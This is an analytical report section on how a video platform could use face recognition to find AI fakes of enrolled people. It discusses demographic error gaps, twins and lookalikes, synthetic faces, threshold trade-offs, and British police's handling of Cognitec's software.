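Most of these results come from portraits, so they don't show how the gaps change for the small, blurred faces common in uploads. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, using three open-source algorithms and about 127,000 portraits of African-American and Caucasian women and men.

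The researchers first compared one-to-one and one-to-many matching. In one-to-one matching with a single threshold, Caucasian men had the lowest false match rate, followed by African-American men, Caucasian women and African-American women. In one-to-many searches, African-American men had the widest margin against error, followed by Caucasian men. The order stayed the same when the researchers gave every group the same number of people and photographs.

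The reversal occurs because these searches have no threshold and return whichever enrolled person scores highest, so an error happens when somebody else outscores the right person. African-American men score so highly against their own earlier photographs that strangers' photographs seldom score higher. A likeness search does have a threshold, and most of the people it searches for aren't enrolled, so they have no earlier photographs in the gallery to outscore a stranger's. For them, the order of the groups in one-to-one comparisons, adjusted for the make-up of the gallery, is probably the better guide. The reversal is still a reason to test the kind of search a platform will run.

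The researchers then blurred and shrank the probes. Scores between different people hardly changed, but scores between two pictures of the same person fell. With ArcFace at the strongest blur, more than 1% of searches for women returned the wrong person. When the probe was 28 by 28 pixels, more than 10% returned the wrong person. The gap between women and men was much larger than the gap between African-American and Caucasian people.

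On a platform that uses a score threshold, lower same-person scores would mostly cause missed matches, though Grother showed that very small pictures can also cause false matches. NIST says that poor photographs may widen or narrow the gap in false matches between groups, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody fully understands the effect. The evidence closest to platform conditions is a study of compressed public video from Brazil. InsightFace, which develops face recognition software, reports in a research digest that the gaps grew sharply on the hardest images and that the order of the groups could change with how the researchers ran the search.

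### Missed matches

Missed matches can leave some groups less protected than others, although NIST finds that missed match rates differ less between groups than false match rates do. It attributes much of the difference to photography. Too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin can hide the features the software needs, and a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person shows the face at an angle. *Lights Camera Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) treats facial brightness as a key reason why software is worse at telling matching faces from non-matching ones for some groups, and tests three ways of controlling for it in pictures of African American and Caucasian women.

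Error rates also vary with age. Grother reported results for a February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, searching a gallery of 1.6 million travellers. The algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photographs showed them as young teenagers, when it searched with pictures taken ten years later. It did best with people between 30 and 60, and it found men more easily than women except in the teenage years. YouTube enrols only adults, but someone could make a fake of a 24-year-old from her school photographs, and the search might well miss it.

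Small differences in the miss rate can matter. The invented platform misses 5% of the 2,000 fakes it searches each day, or 100. Suppose 400 of those fakes depict members of one group, and the system misses 10% of them and 3.75% of the other 1,600. That group would appear in 20% of all the fakes but 40% of the ones the system misses.

One demographic group can have more false matches but fewer missed matches than another. Bhatta and colleagues report that recent studies agree on this pattern for African-American men compared with Caucasian men. If a platform raises its match threshold to reduce false matches in one group, it may therefore miss more fakes of enrolled people in another.

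### What a platform can do

The easiest remedy is to choose a better algorithm. NIST publishes error rates by demographic group and summarises the differences in two ways: the highest group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal the rates are. A platform should also look at the error rates themselves, since an algorithm with equally high error rates for every group would do well on both measures.

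NIST's search results are a limited guide because they cover four regions, use country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and come from one gallery. NIST says its false positive identification rates don't carry over to other galleries. Some of the algorithms with similar rates across groups may also lower the similarity scores between different people, which probably makes them miss more true matches.

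Retraining can help, but balancing the training pictures may not be enough. Studies by Klare and others in 2012 and by Vítor Albiero and others in 2020, both cited by Bhatta and colleagues, found that balanced training data did not produce balanced accuracy. NIST attributes the differences both to a lack of diverse data and to developers not training their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. Some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, so making equal rates an explicit training goal looks more promising than balancing the photographs alone. A platform that buys its software can't retrain it, but it can ask the developer to do this, as Grother recommends.

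In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021), Drozdowski and colleagues mention adding synthetic faces to balance the gallery. A platform that did this would create more chances of a false match for the smaller group and remove none for the larger one. It also shouldn't turn people away to keep the gallery balanced, because they enrol for protection.

Another approach is to check whether the person in the upload is enrolled at all. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a method that checks where the top candidate's other enrolled pictures rank. They should also be near the top if the match is right, but will usually be scattered further down if the person isn't enrolled. The method was about equally accurate across demographic groups. It needs several pictures of each enrolled person, which a platform could take from the person's own videos, but someone who has never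 posted a video may have only a selfie.

Whatever software it uses, a platform has to keep measuring each group's error rate. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) warns that scores shift with image quality and with the size and make-up of the gallery, so a threshold chosen in advance can become unsuitable later. Suppose the invented platform checks 1,000 flags and finds that 170 show strangers. If error rates were equal, a group that makes up a tenth of all strangers scanned would account for about 17 of the 170, give or take 4. If the group's error rate were double everyone else's, it would account for about 31, which staff would notice, but they could easily miss a rate 30% higher.

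To count falsely matched strangers by demographic group, staff would have to guess the ethnicity of people who never gave consent. Most false matches are between people from the same group, so the platform could instead count them by the enrolled person's group, using the date of birth, sex and sometimes place of birth on their identity document. This would still need a clear legal basis, because people provide those documents for a different purpose.

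Flags don't show which matches the system missed, so to measure those the platform would have to make AI depictions of volunteers from each group, with their consent, and run them through the search. To reduce false matches, it could raise the threshold until the worst-affected group's FPIR is acceptable, as NIST advises, or use separate thresholds for different groups, but either choice changes how many fakes the system misses.

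## Lookalikes, relatives and invented faces

Within every demographic group, some pairs of faces are far more likely than others to cause a false match. An enrolled singer may closely resemble her twin sister, an unrelated woman in another country, or an AI-generated character that was not based on her. The false match rate (FMR) for such pairs can be thousands of times the average, and for identical twins it is close to 100%.

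### Why a large gallery contains strong lookalikes

A stranger's best wrong score is the highest score her face gets against anyone in the gallery. Let F(s) be the share of comparisons between different people that score below s. As in the formula for FPIR, the chance that all N of her scores stay below s is F(s)^N, which shrinks as N grows, so her best wrong score tends to rise. A true score depends only on the two pictures of the same person being compared, so enrolling other people does not change it.

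If scores between strangers followed a bell curve, the median highest score when comparing a face with a gallery of strangers would be 3.2 standard deviations above the average for a gallery of 1,000, 3.8 for 10,000 and 4.8 for a million. The invented platform's threshold, set at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a billion, would be six standard deviations above the average, so most strangers would score well below it. But the platform makes about 10 trillion comparisons a day, and the highest score among that many pairs of strangers would typically be 7.4 standard deviations above the average, so the platform is practically certain to encounter strong lookalikes even though any one stranger is unlikely to be one.

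Tests on real photographs show the same rise. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports searches of police photographs of African-American men for eight people whose own pictures had been left out. The highest-scoring wrong match averaged 0.181 in a gallery of 500 pictures, 0.249 in one of 5,000 and 0.406 in one of about 24,000. With only eight people, the difference between the two smaller galleries could be chance. The largest gallery also came from a later release of the same collection, which may account for some of the increase.

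The researchers, who were studying police photo line-ups, also cite earlier work by Pangelinan and others, who found that the scores of wrong candidates rise with the number of enrolled people while true scores stay largely unchanged. True scores do rise with the number of enrolled pictures of the right person, because Bhatta and colleagues kept only the best score among them. Enrolling several pictures of each person helps the system find them, but it also adds pictures that a stranger's face could match.

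### Twins and other relatives

According to Grother, about 0.7% of Americans are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins. Since 1980, the rate of identical twins has risen by half and the rate of fraternal twins has nearly doubled. About 58% of fraternal pairs are the same sex. Fraternal twins are a little more common in West Africa than in the United States, and much less common in East Asia.

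NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) tested how well face recognition software tells twins apart, using 5,938 pictures of 698 pairs of twins. Some were high-quality portraits taken by a university team at the Twins Days festivals, and the rest came from US immigration records. For each algorithm, NIST set a threshold that gave an FMR of 1 in 10,000 for unrelated people of the same sex, then compared each twin with the other. The table shows the festival results for five algorithms that did well on ordinary mugshots.

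| Pair | Share of Americans with such a twin | FMR |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | 0.7% | 99.5% to 99.6% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | about 1.4% | 78% to 85% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | about 1.0% | 3% to 16% |
| Unrelated people of the same sex | | 0.01% |

Algorithms that were more accurate on mugshots were no better at separating same-sex twins, and the few that seldom confused identical twins were so inaccurate that they also failed to match two pictures of the same twin. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because identical twins score about as high as two mugshots of one person. Hanaoka and colleagues say that a threshold strict enough to separate them would miss so many true matches that the software would be useless. Twins' similarity scores fall as they age, but usually stay above the threshold.

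The figures for fraternal twins are less certain, because 90.5% of the festival pictures showed identical twins and only 2.8% showed fraternal twins of different sexes. The test also left out ordinary siblings, parents and children. Fraternal twins share about as many genes as other siblings, so their rates are a reasonable guess for brothers or sisters close in age. A larger age gap probably lowers the rates. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to confuse "twins and siblings that look like you".

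If the invented platform's enrolled people are twins as often as Americans are, about 7,000 of them have an identical twin and 14,000 have a fraternal twin of the same sex. If each of the 7,000 identical siblings appears in one searched upload a month and nearly always matches, the system would flag about 230 of those uploads a day, compared with 9,950 daily flags for strangers. But those flags would affect the same families every month, and raising the threshold would hardly reduce them. If both twins enrol, each will find the other's videos in her own list. FPIR doesn't count these errors, because both twins are in the gallery.

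One possible remedy is to compare skin texture, which differs even between identical twins. Hanaoka and colleagues mention a patented method that needs about 120 pixels between the eyes. The immigration pictures averaged 38, and many face recognition networks shrink larger pictures before processing them. A close-up in a sharp video might have enough detail, but a face in the background of a wedding would not.

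People may not do better than software. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* (2023), Parde, Strehle and colleagues had 87 students and a face recognition network judge whether pairs of pictures showed one person or two. Both did worse on identical twins than on unrelated people, and the network equalled or beat every student in all but one condition. Grother thinks people may be better than algorithms at telling twins and siblings apart if the pictures are good enough. That may be compatible with the study, because the students saw only the inner part of the face, without the hair or ears.

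### Unrelated people who look alike

In *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (2022), Joshi, Rigau and colleagues ran three face recognition algorithms on 32 pairs of unrelated doubles photographed by the Canadian artist François Brunelle. All three algorithms matched the two faces in 16 pairs. Brunelle had picked these people because they looked alike, so the study can't show how common such doubles are, but it shows that software's matches often differ from human judgments of resemblance.

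*Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for a larger collection of 400 pairs of lookalikes, mostly celebrities, which the researchers found by searching the web for words such as "doppelgängers". At a threshold that falsely matched 0.1% of random pairs, face recognition systems matched about 30% of the lookalikes, 300 times the rate for random pairs. Most of the pairs still didn't match, although somebody had called them lookalikes. The invented platform's threshold is a million times stricter, so a much smaller share of these pairs would match there.

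Rathgeb and colleagues then built a second check to separate lookalikes from true matches. Their software subtracts one face template from the other, number by number, and feeds the 512 differences to a classifier. They trained the classifier on artificial lookalikes made by blending one person's face into another's. At the setting where the two error rates were equal, the check accepted about 2.7% of lookalikes as the same person and rejected about 2.7% of true matches.

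If it worked as well on the invented platform, it would cut the 9,950 daily flags for strangers to about 270, but would also miss about 50 of the 1,900 AI depictions the system finds. It would probably do worse, because the researchers tested it on mostly frontal photographs of people who web users thought looked alike, whereas the platform would apply it to small, blurred faces that its own software had already scored as nearly identical.

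*Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (Sami, Soleymani and colleagues, 2022) estimates how common strong lookalikes are, using the average similarity score between identical twins as the threshold. The researchers used the FaceNet network to compare 15,455 people who were not known to be related, mostly celebrities and university students. About 1 comparison in 300,000 reached that score. Such pairs are rare, as the researchers say, but at that rate a stranger searched against a million people would get about three scores that high on average, with a 96% chance of at least one.

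This number depends heavily on the software. On a smaller set of 5,295 people, a commercial matcher scored about 1 comparison in 1,700 as high as it scores twins, nearly 170 times as often as FaceNet reached its own twin level on the same set. Newer networks probably tell strangers apart better than either. The sample was mostly white and young, so it can't show how the rate varies between groups.

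### Faces that belong to nobody

An AI-generated face that wasn't copied from a real person can also match someone who has enrolled. An AI-content detector could show that a lookalike's cooking video is real footage, but it would correctly identify an invented character as AI-made, making the false match look more like a real violation.

Some companies want to train face recognition on invented people to protect the privacy of real ones, so researchers have studied how much generated faces resemble real faces. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compared generated faces with the photographs used to train their generators. At a threshold that falsely matched 1 in 10,000 pairs, almost every generated face matched at least one training photograph.

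A match between a generated face and a real photograph does not by itself show copying. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) found that at an FMR of 0.1%, every face in some generated sets matched a photograph in large collections that its generator had never used. Collections this large contain many lookalikes. One held 494,000 photographs, so by the formula N × FMR any face would be expected to match several hundred of them.

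The results also varied widely between algorithms, so two platforms could get very different numbers of false matches from the same images. When the researchers compared one set of generated faces with celebrity photographs, one algorithm matched 0.3% of the faces and another matched 97.4%, although both had thresholds meant to give the same FMR.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for ordinary resemblance. For each generated face, they find the most similar real face, and for each real face, the most similar face of a different real person. Their measure is the chance, out of 100, that a random generated face has a closer match than a random real face. A value of 50 means that generated faces resemble real people no more than real people resemble one another, and a higher value suggests copying. They found copying in three of the nine sets they examined, and most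 generated faces drew on several real people rather than one.

If the other six sets are typical, an invented face is about as likely as a real stranger's to match an enrolled person, a chance of 1 in 1,000 on the hypothetical platform. If a million of the faces the platform searches each day belonged to invented characters, it would flag about 1,000 of them. The risk of a false match is probably greater for celebrities, since several common training collections consist of celebrity photographs. Most of the sets of invented faces came from generators built for research, and commercial video tools may behave differently.

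The dispute over Tilly Norwood, an AI-made actress whom the production company Particle6 promoted in September 2025, shows how hard it is to tell whether a resemblance is a coincidence. The Scottish actor Briony Monroe said she believed the company had used her image to create the character, and the British actors' union Equity supported her. The company denied using anyone's likeness. A high face-matching score between Monroe and Norwood would support her claim that they look alike, but it would not show that anyone had copied her, because a coincidence could produce the same score.

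### What "readily identifiable" means

The NO FAKES Act covers a digital replica that is "readily identifiable" as the voice or likeness of a particular person. California's law on the commercial use of likenesses uses the same phrase for photographs, and the test is whether someone looking with the naked eye can reasonably tell that the picture shows the person who is complaining. A face-matching score doesn't measure whether a viewer could identify the person. The software usually compares only cropped faces, while a viewer also sees the hair, clothes and setting, and may hear a voice or read a name in the title.

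The evidence suggests that people and software only partly agree about faces. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* found that similarity ratings from people and from a network were correlated in six of nine kinds of image pair, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.63. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 177 people with ten networks and found moderate agreement on pictures of the same person but "striking disagreement" on pictures of different people. Platforms most need the two to agree on pictures of different people, because those are the pairs that can produce false matches.

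Sami and colleagues found a similar gap between match scores and resemblance. They trained a second network to measure how alike two faces look, using identical twins as examples of similar faces. Pairs with high match scores tended to have high resemblance scores too, but the resemblance scores varied widely, and the commercial matcher gave high scores to several pairs that looked less alike than the average pair of twins. By the resemblance measure, 39.8% of the 15,455 people had at least one double who resembled them as much as average identical twins resemble each other. When the researchers raised the threshold to the level of the most similar quarter of twins, the share fell to 1.5%.

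Viewers recognise famous people more easily, but fame does not affect the software's score. Millions of people would recognise a film star from a few frames, while only pupils and neighbours would recognise an enrolled schoolteacher, even if his score were just as high. Some false matches will therefore involve strangers whom no viewer would mistake for the enrolled person, and some convincing imitations will score too low for the system to flag.

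### Five hard cases

Suppose a film actor has enrolled on a platform with a threshold of 0.70, and the system compares him with the people and characters below.

A plumber who looks like the actor posts a video blog, and his face scores 0.78 against the actor's template. The platform can't tell from the score which man is in the video, or whether the footage is real and therefore outside a rule against AI depictions. If the plumber also enrolled, his videos would probably score around 0.90 against his own template, and a system that reported only the best match would stop sending them to the actor. But he would have to give the platform an identity document and a face scan to have his own videos left alone.

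A paid impersonator wears the actor's haircut and copies his voice at corporate parties. Everyone in the room knows whom he is imitating, but the software might score him at only 0.55. Rathgeb and colleagues note that the impersonators in one standard collection had a rather low chance of a false match with their targets. Even if make-up raised the score above 0.70, the video would still be real footage. Imitation can be unlawful without AI, as when a New York court in 1984 stopped Christian Dior from using an advertisement in which a lookalike posed as Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, but a face score can't show whether an imitation is unlawful. It could help detect AI use, because if the impersonator's videos usually score 0.55 and a new one scores 0.92, somebody may have used AI to put the actor's face over the impersonator's.

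The actor's identical twin posts a holiday video that scores 0.91, as high as the actor's own interviews. Unlike the plumber, he would gain little by enrolling, because his videos would match both templates about equally well. An identity document with the same date of birth and a different first name would explain the match but wouldn't show which brother is in the video. The score also can't distinguish an AI video the twin makes of himself from one he makes of his brother and claims is of himself. The platform would need other evidence, such as the original recording or proof of where each brother was on the day of filming.

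The plumber then sells an insurance company the right to make an AI avatar of him for its advertisements. The avatar scores 0.78 against the actor, an AI-content detector correctly classifies it as AI-made, and the actor truthfully says that he never agreed to it. All of this suggests a violation, but the face belongs to the plumber, who was paid for it. His contract and the recordings the company used would show this, and a higher score against his own photographs than against the actor's would support it. But the company may have hired him because he looks like the actor, and the score would be the same whatever its motive. If viewers readily identify the actor in the advertisement, the plumber's consent may not settle the actor's complaint.

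In an AI-made crime series, the detective also scores 0.78 against the actor. No real person plays the detective, so nobody can produce a contract or identity document to explain the match. The score could come from chance, from a generator that had learned the actor's face from its training pictures, or from a producer who typed his name into the prompt. Prompts, reference pictures and early drafts could help to separate these explanations. Running the character through several unrelated algorithms would show whether only one of them found the resemblance, but not how it arose. Under a "readily identifiable" test, even a coincidental resemblance might break the rules, because the test depends on whom viewers recognise in the finished picture.

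## Choosing the similarity threshold

A lookalike who scores 0.78 against an enrolled actor causes a false match if the platform's threshold is 0.70, but not if it is 0.80. The software doesn't determine which threshold is right. Grother describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy. On a platform, that policy is how many false matches to accept in order to find more fakes.

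### From a tolerable number of mistakes to a threshold

A platform should first decide how many false matches it is prepared to cause each day, because people outside the engineering team can understand and debate that number. Suppose the managers of the invented platform choose 1,000. The system searches about 9.95 million strangers a day, so only about 1 in 10,000 of them can match anyone, an FPIR of 0.01%. Dividing that by the million people in the gallery, which reverses the earlier formula, gives an FMR of 1 in 10 billion.

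Developers usually supply a table of thresholds and the FMR at each one, but they probably measured those rates on portraits, so the table is only a starting point. The platform can find the threshold for its own uploads by drawing a million faces at random from several weeks of searches and recording the highest score each face gets against the gallery. Using several weeks of searches keeps one widely copied clip from distorting the sample. Staff then sort the faces by score and work down from the top, marking each one as the enrolled person or a stranger. The threshold is the score of the hundredth stranger, because about 1 stranger in 10,000 scores that high. Staff would have to check about 4,800 faces, most of them from real clips of enrolled people. Chance could put the true FPIR about 20% above or below the target. The method also works for algorithms that don't follow the formula,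 because it measures FPIR directly.

Staff then have to find out what the threshold will miss. Clips from enrolled people's own channels can serve as test cases for real footage, but to test for fakes they need AI depictions made with volunteers' consent. Suppose the software finds 95% of both at an FMR of 1 in a billion and 90% at 1 in 10 billion. A day on the platform then looks like this:

| | FMR 1 in 1 billion | FMR 1 in 10 billion |
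|---|---|---|
| Strangers flagged | 9,950 | 995 |
| AI depictions found | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| AI depictions missed | 100 | 200 |
| Real clips of enrolled people flagged | 47,500 | 45,000 |
| All flags | 59,350 | 47,795 |

The stricter setting spares about 8,955 strangers a day and misses twice as many fakes.

Setting the threshold to limit how many candidates go to human reviewers, as NIST notes some owners do, would work badly here. Most of the flags are real clips of enrolled people, which score as high as the fakes do, so a higher threshold removes both at about the same rate. If each flag takes a minute to review, the looser setting needs about 124 people working eight-hour days and the stricter one about 100. Raising the threshold until a team of 50 could review all the flags would make the system miss more than half of the fakes.

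### The trade-off curve

Engineers show the choice as a curve, with FPIR on one axis, FNIR on the other and a point for every possible threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives five points for the software that British police use to search custody photographs:

| Threshold | Strangers falsely matched (FPIR) | Enrolled people missed (FNIR) |
|---|---|---|
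| 0.70 | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 8.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 avoids false matches for about 20 in every 100 strangers and misses 0.3 more in every 100 enrolled people. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 avoids false matches for 0.2 in every 100 strangers and misses 5.5 more in every 100 enrolled people. The first increase is well worth making. The second usually isn't, though a system that searches millions of strangers a day might still need it.

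Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but increases missed matches, and lowering it does the reverse. Only better software or better pictures can lower both error rates together. The tradeoff also differs by demographic group, so a single threshold gives each group different error rates.

A platform could do without a threshold and review the best candidates from every search, as in NIST's investigation tests. In an example from Grother, a search returns eight candidates, and the top two score 3.142 and 2.998. An investigator looks at all eight, whereas a system with a threshold of 3.0 reports only the first.

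A detective with one photograph of one suspect can check eight faces. The invented platform would have to check 80 million a day, so it needs a threshold even if a person reviews every flag, and it should ignore accuracy figures from tests without one. With no threshold, the police software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but with a threshold of 0.80 it matched 2.7% of strangers to somebody.

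### What each mistake costs

On the invented platform, the stricter setting avoids flagging 8,955 strangers but misses 100 more fakes. It is the better choice if missing a fake is less than about 90 times as bad as flagging a stranger. If the managers also count the 2,500 real clips that the system no longer flags, and consider flagging one as bad as flagging a stranger, the limit rises to about 115 times.

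The answer also depends on how common fakes are. With 20,000 fakes a day instead of 2,000, the stricter setting would miss 1,000 more of them but spare the same number of strangers, so the break-even point would fall to about 9. A platform might therefore lower its threshold during an election and raise it again afterwards.

Missing an AI clip of an enrolled footballer juggling oranges does little harm, and he might have left it online anyway. Few people would flag 90 strangers to catch it, so the stricter setting is better. An AI-made sexual video of a schoolteacher, however, can do lasting damage within hours. If a flag only puts a video on a list for review, 90 needless reviews seem acceptable to find the fake. If a flag blocks the video automatically, each false match does far more harm, and the platform has a reason to be stricter, even with intimate fakes.

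The face matcher can't distinguish between kinds of video, but the platform can run a nudity detector first and use a lower matching threshold for the videos it picks out. If 100,000 of the day's faces come from such videos, an FMR of 1 in 100 million would flag about 1,000 strangers among them. The same setting for all uploads would flag 99,000. However, a false match in these videos is unusually unpleasant. An adult performer could post a lawful video of herself and have it appear in the review list of a stranger she resembles. The platform's staff should therefore check these flags before the enrolled person sees them.

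### How British police raised their threshold and lowered it again

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for the face of an unknown suspect. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), which the government published with the laboratory's test on 4 December 2025. The software was version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan, made by the German company Cognitec.

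The National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The gallery held equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,914 of the searches the volunteer wasn't in the gallery, so anyone the software returned was a false match. At a threshold of 0.90 it returned nobody. At 0.80 the results differed enormously between groups:

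| Group | Falsely matched at 0.80 | Missed at 0.80 | Missed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

The software also falsely matched younger volunteers more often, at 5.2% of those in their twenties compared with 0.1% of those aged 42 or over. The samples are small, with only 60 Black women, and the standard error on their 9.9% rate is 2.6 percentage points, but the gap between Black and white women is far too large to be due to chance.

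Police chiefs had known about the problem since September 2024, when they learned of an earlier finding by the laboratory that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

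At 25,000 searches a month, that drop means about 10,500 fewer searches returning a possible match. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of correct matches. If police pictures were as good as the volunteers' portraits, most of the lost leads must have been false. But police often search with stills from security cameras, on which correct matches score lower, so the higher threshold probably hid some real suspects too. The council could have checked a sample of the lost leads against the outcomes of the investigations. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe include the fall in leads and the forces' complaints, but not that comparison.

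The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office said that at that threshold the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. Error rates in real searches are almost certainly higher than in the test, because the police gallery holds about 100 times as many photographs.

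The Home Office says in its defence that a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every result, and that no one acts on a match alone. That is a reasonable argument for a lower threshold if the checks work. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some officers had relied too heavily on the results, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a face recognition vendor, reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% in 2024, although the two figures may not cover quite the same searches.

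Other public bodies objected to the secrecy as well as the errors. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO, the data protection regulator, about the bias. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

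A false match in a police search harms someone in the gallery, who may become a suspect, while a false match on a platform mainly harms the stranger in the upload. In both cases, the people who choose the threshold are much more aware of one kind of error than the other. Police forces noticed the missing leads straight away, but people wrongly suggested as suspects had no way of knowing about it. If a platform's enrolled celebrities complain about missed fakes, it will be under similar pressure to lower its threshold, because most wrongly flagged uploaders will be strangers with small audiences.

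### One threshold for everyone, or several

The main argument for a single threshold is practical. NIST points out that a system usually has no way to adjust its threshold to the person in the probe picture. A single threshold is also easy to explain and audit, and it doesn't require the platform to sort people by race or sex.

Using the same threshold for everyone produces unequal results. Raising it reduces the number of people harmed, but false matches and missed matches still affect some groups more than others. In the police test, a threshold of 0.90 removed every false match, but the software then missed 17% of Black men and only 1% of Asian men. The laboratory also notes that raising the threshold increases the relative imbalance in false matches even as it reduces them for every group. Statistical tests can fail to detect this imbalance. At 0.85, the software still falsely matched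 1.2% of Black women and no white women, but the laboratory judged the differences at that setting not statistically significant.

Separate thresholds for each group would directly address the imbalance. In a likeness search, a platform could set them by the enrolled person's group, without having to classify strangers. If it used the police software with thresholds of 0.80 for white people and 0.85 for Black people, the false match rate for Black people would fall from 5.5% to 0.6%. But the software would miss 3.2% of Black people and only 1.3% of white people, so fakes of Black people would go undetected more than twice as often.

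Error rates also vary within broad groups. Black men had a false match rate of only 0.4% at 0.80, yet the higher threshold would raise their miss rate from 1.1% to 4.7% to fix a problem that mostly affects Black women. Narrower groups would help, but the platform would then have to decide where to put people who fit none of them. The laboratory had 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity and gives no separate error rates for them. A rule that openly gives people weaker protection because of their race would probably also face legal challenges in many countries.

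The platform can avoid using racial categories by setting a separate threshold for each enrolled person. It can compare each person's template with the other 999,999 in the gallery and set a higher threshold for people whose templates score unusually high against other people's. If the software gives unusually high similarity scores to different people in one group, many people in that group will get higher thresholds without anyone recording which group they belong to.

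Raising the threshold only for people whose faces cause many false matches could spare far more strangers per missed fake than raising it for everyone. Suppose 1% of the people enrolled on the hypothetical platform, or 10,000 people, have faces that cause false matches 50 times as often as everyone else's. They would account for about a third of the 9,950 daily false matches. Raising their thresholds until their faces cause false matches no more often than other people's would spare about 3,300 strangers a day. If these 10,000 people appear in 1% of the fakes, and the software now finds 85% of those instead of 95%, the platform misses 2 more fakes a day. That is more than 1,600 strangers spared for each extra fake missed, compared with about 90 when the threshold is raised for everyone.

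Setting a higher threshold for people with common kinds of faces would give them less protection than other people through no choice of their own, so the platform should tell them and let them decline the higher threshold. The method also relies on extrapolation, because a million comparisons can't directly measure a false match rate of 1 in a billion. Like any higher threshold, it wouldn't separate identical twins.

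When one lookalike repeatedly causes false matches, an exception is better than a higher threshold. If an enrolled actress has dismissed matches to the same cook's videos ten times, the platform could stop reporting matches from the cook's channel, without storing a template of the cook's face. The channel would then be a convenient place to post fakes of the actress, so the exception should lapse if a new video scores much higher than the cook's videos usually do.

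A sensible arrangement would be one threshold for everybody, a lower one for sexual content, and higher ones for people who cause many false matches and agree to the change. Separate thresholds for different groups look like a last resort for a platform that can't get better software. Replacing the software may be the better remedy. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the algorithm the police plan to switch to, from the French supplier Idemia, made no errors of either kind for any group on the same photographs at thresholds between 3052 and 3981.

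That result doesn't show that the software would make no errors on a platform. Even with no false matches in 3,914 searches, the true FPIR could be as high as about 1 in 1,300, which would mean about 7,600 strangers falsely matched a day on the invented platform. The uncertainty is larger than that, because the searches involved only about 400 people and the gallery was less than a fifth the size of the platform's.

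### When to set the threshold again

A threshold is right only for the gallery and software the platform measured it on. If the invented platform grew from 1 million enrolled people to 4 million and kept the threshold that gives an FMR of 1 in a billion, the system would flag about 39,700 strangers a day instead of 9,950. Getting back to 9,950 would require an FMR of 1 in 4 billion, which would make the system miss more fakes. Growth can also change the mix of people enrolled, so staff should repeat the counts for each group as well as the total.

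Each algorithm has its own scale of scores, so new software needs a new threshold. The British police's replacement software uses scores in the thousands, so a threshold of 0.80 carried over from Cognitec's software would count practically every comparison as a match. Reusing a threshold is more dangerous when the two scales look alike, because the mistake is less obvious. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge reported that a 2023 test of the live face recognition system used by London's Metropolitan Police found no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above. Differences did appear at 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. That system used NEC's software, whereas 0.80 was far too low to prevent such differences with Cognitec's.

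Even two algorithms from one developer can need different thresholds. In NIST's 2019 tests, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found the threshold at which each algorithm falsely matched 0.03% of white men. It was 3.358 for one algorithm from the developer 3DiVi and 3.571 for another. An operator who switched from the first to the second without changing the threshold would have falsely matched between 3% and 30% of white men, at least 100 times as many as intended. For two algorithms from Camvi, the thresholds were 0.848 and 0.639, so keeping the first algorithm's threshold after switching to the second would have made the search much too strict and hidden many correct matches.

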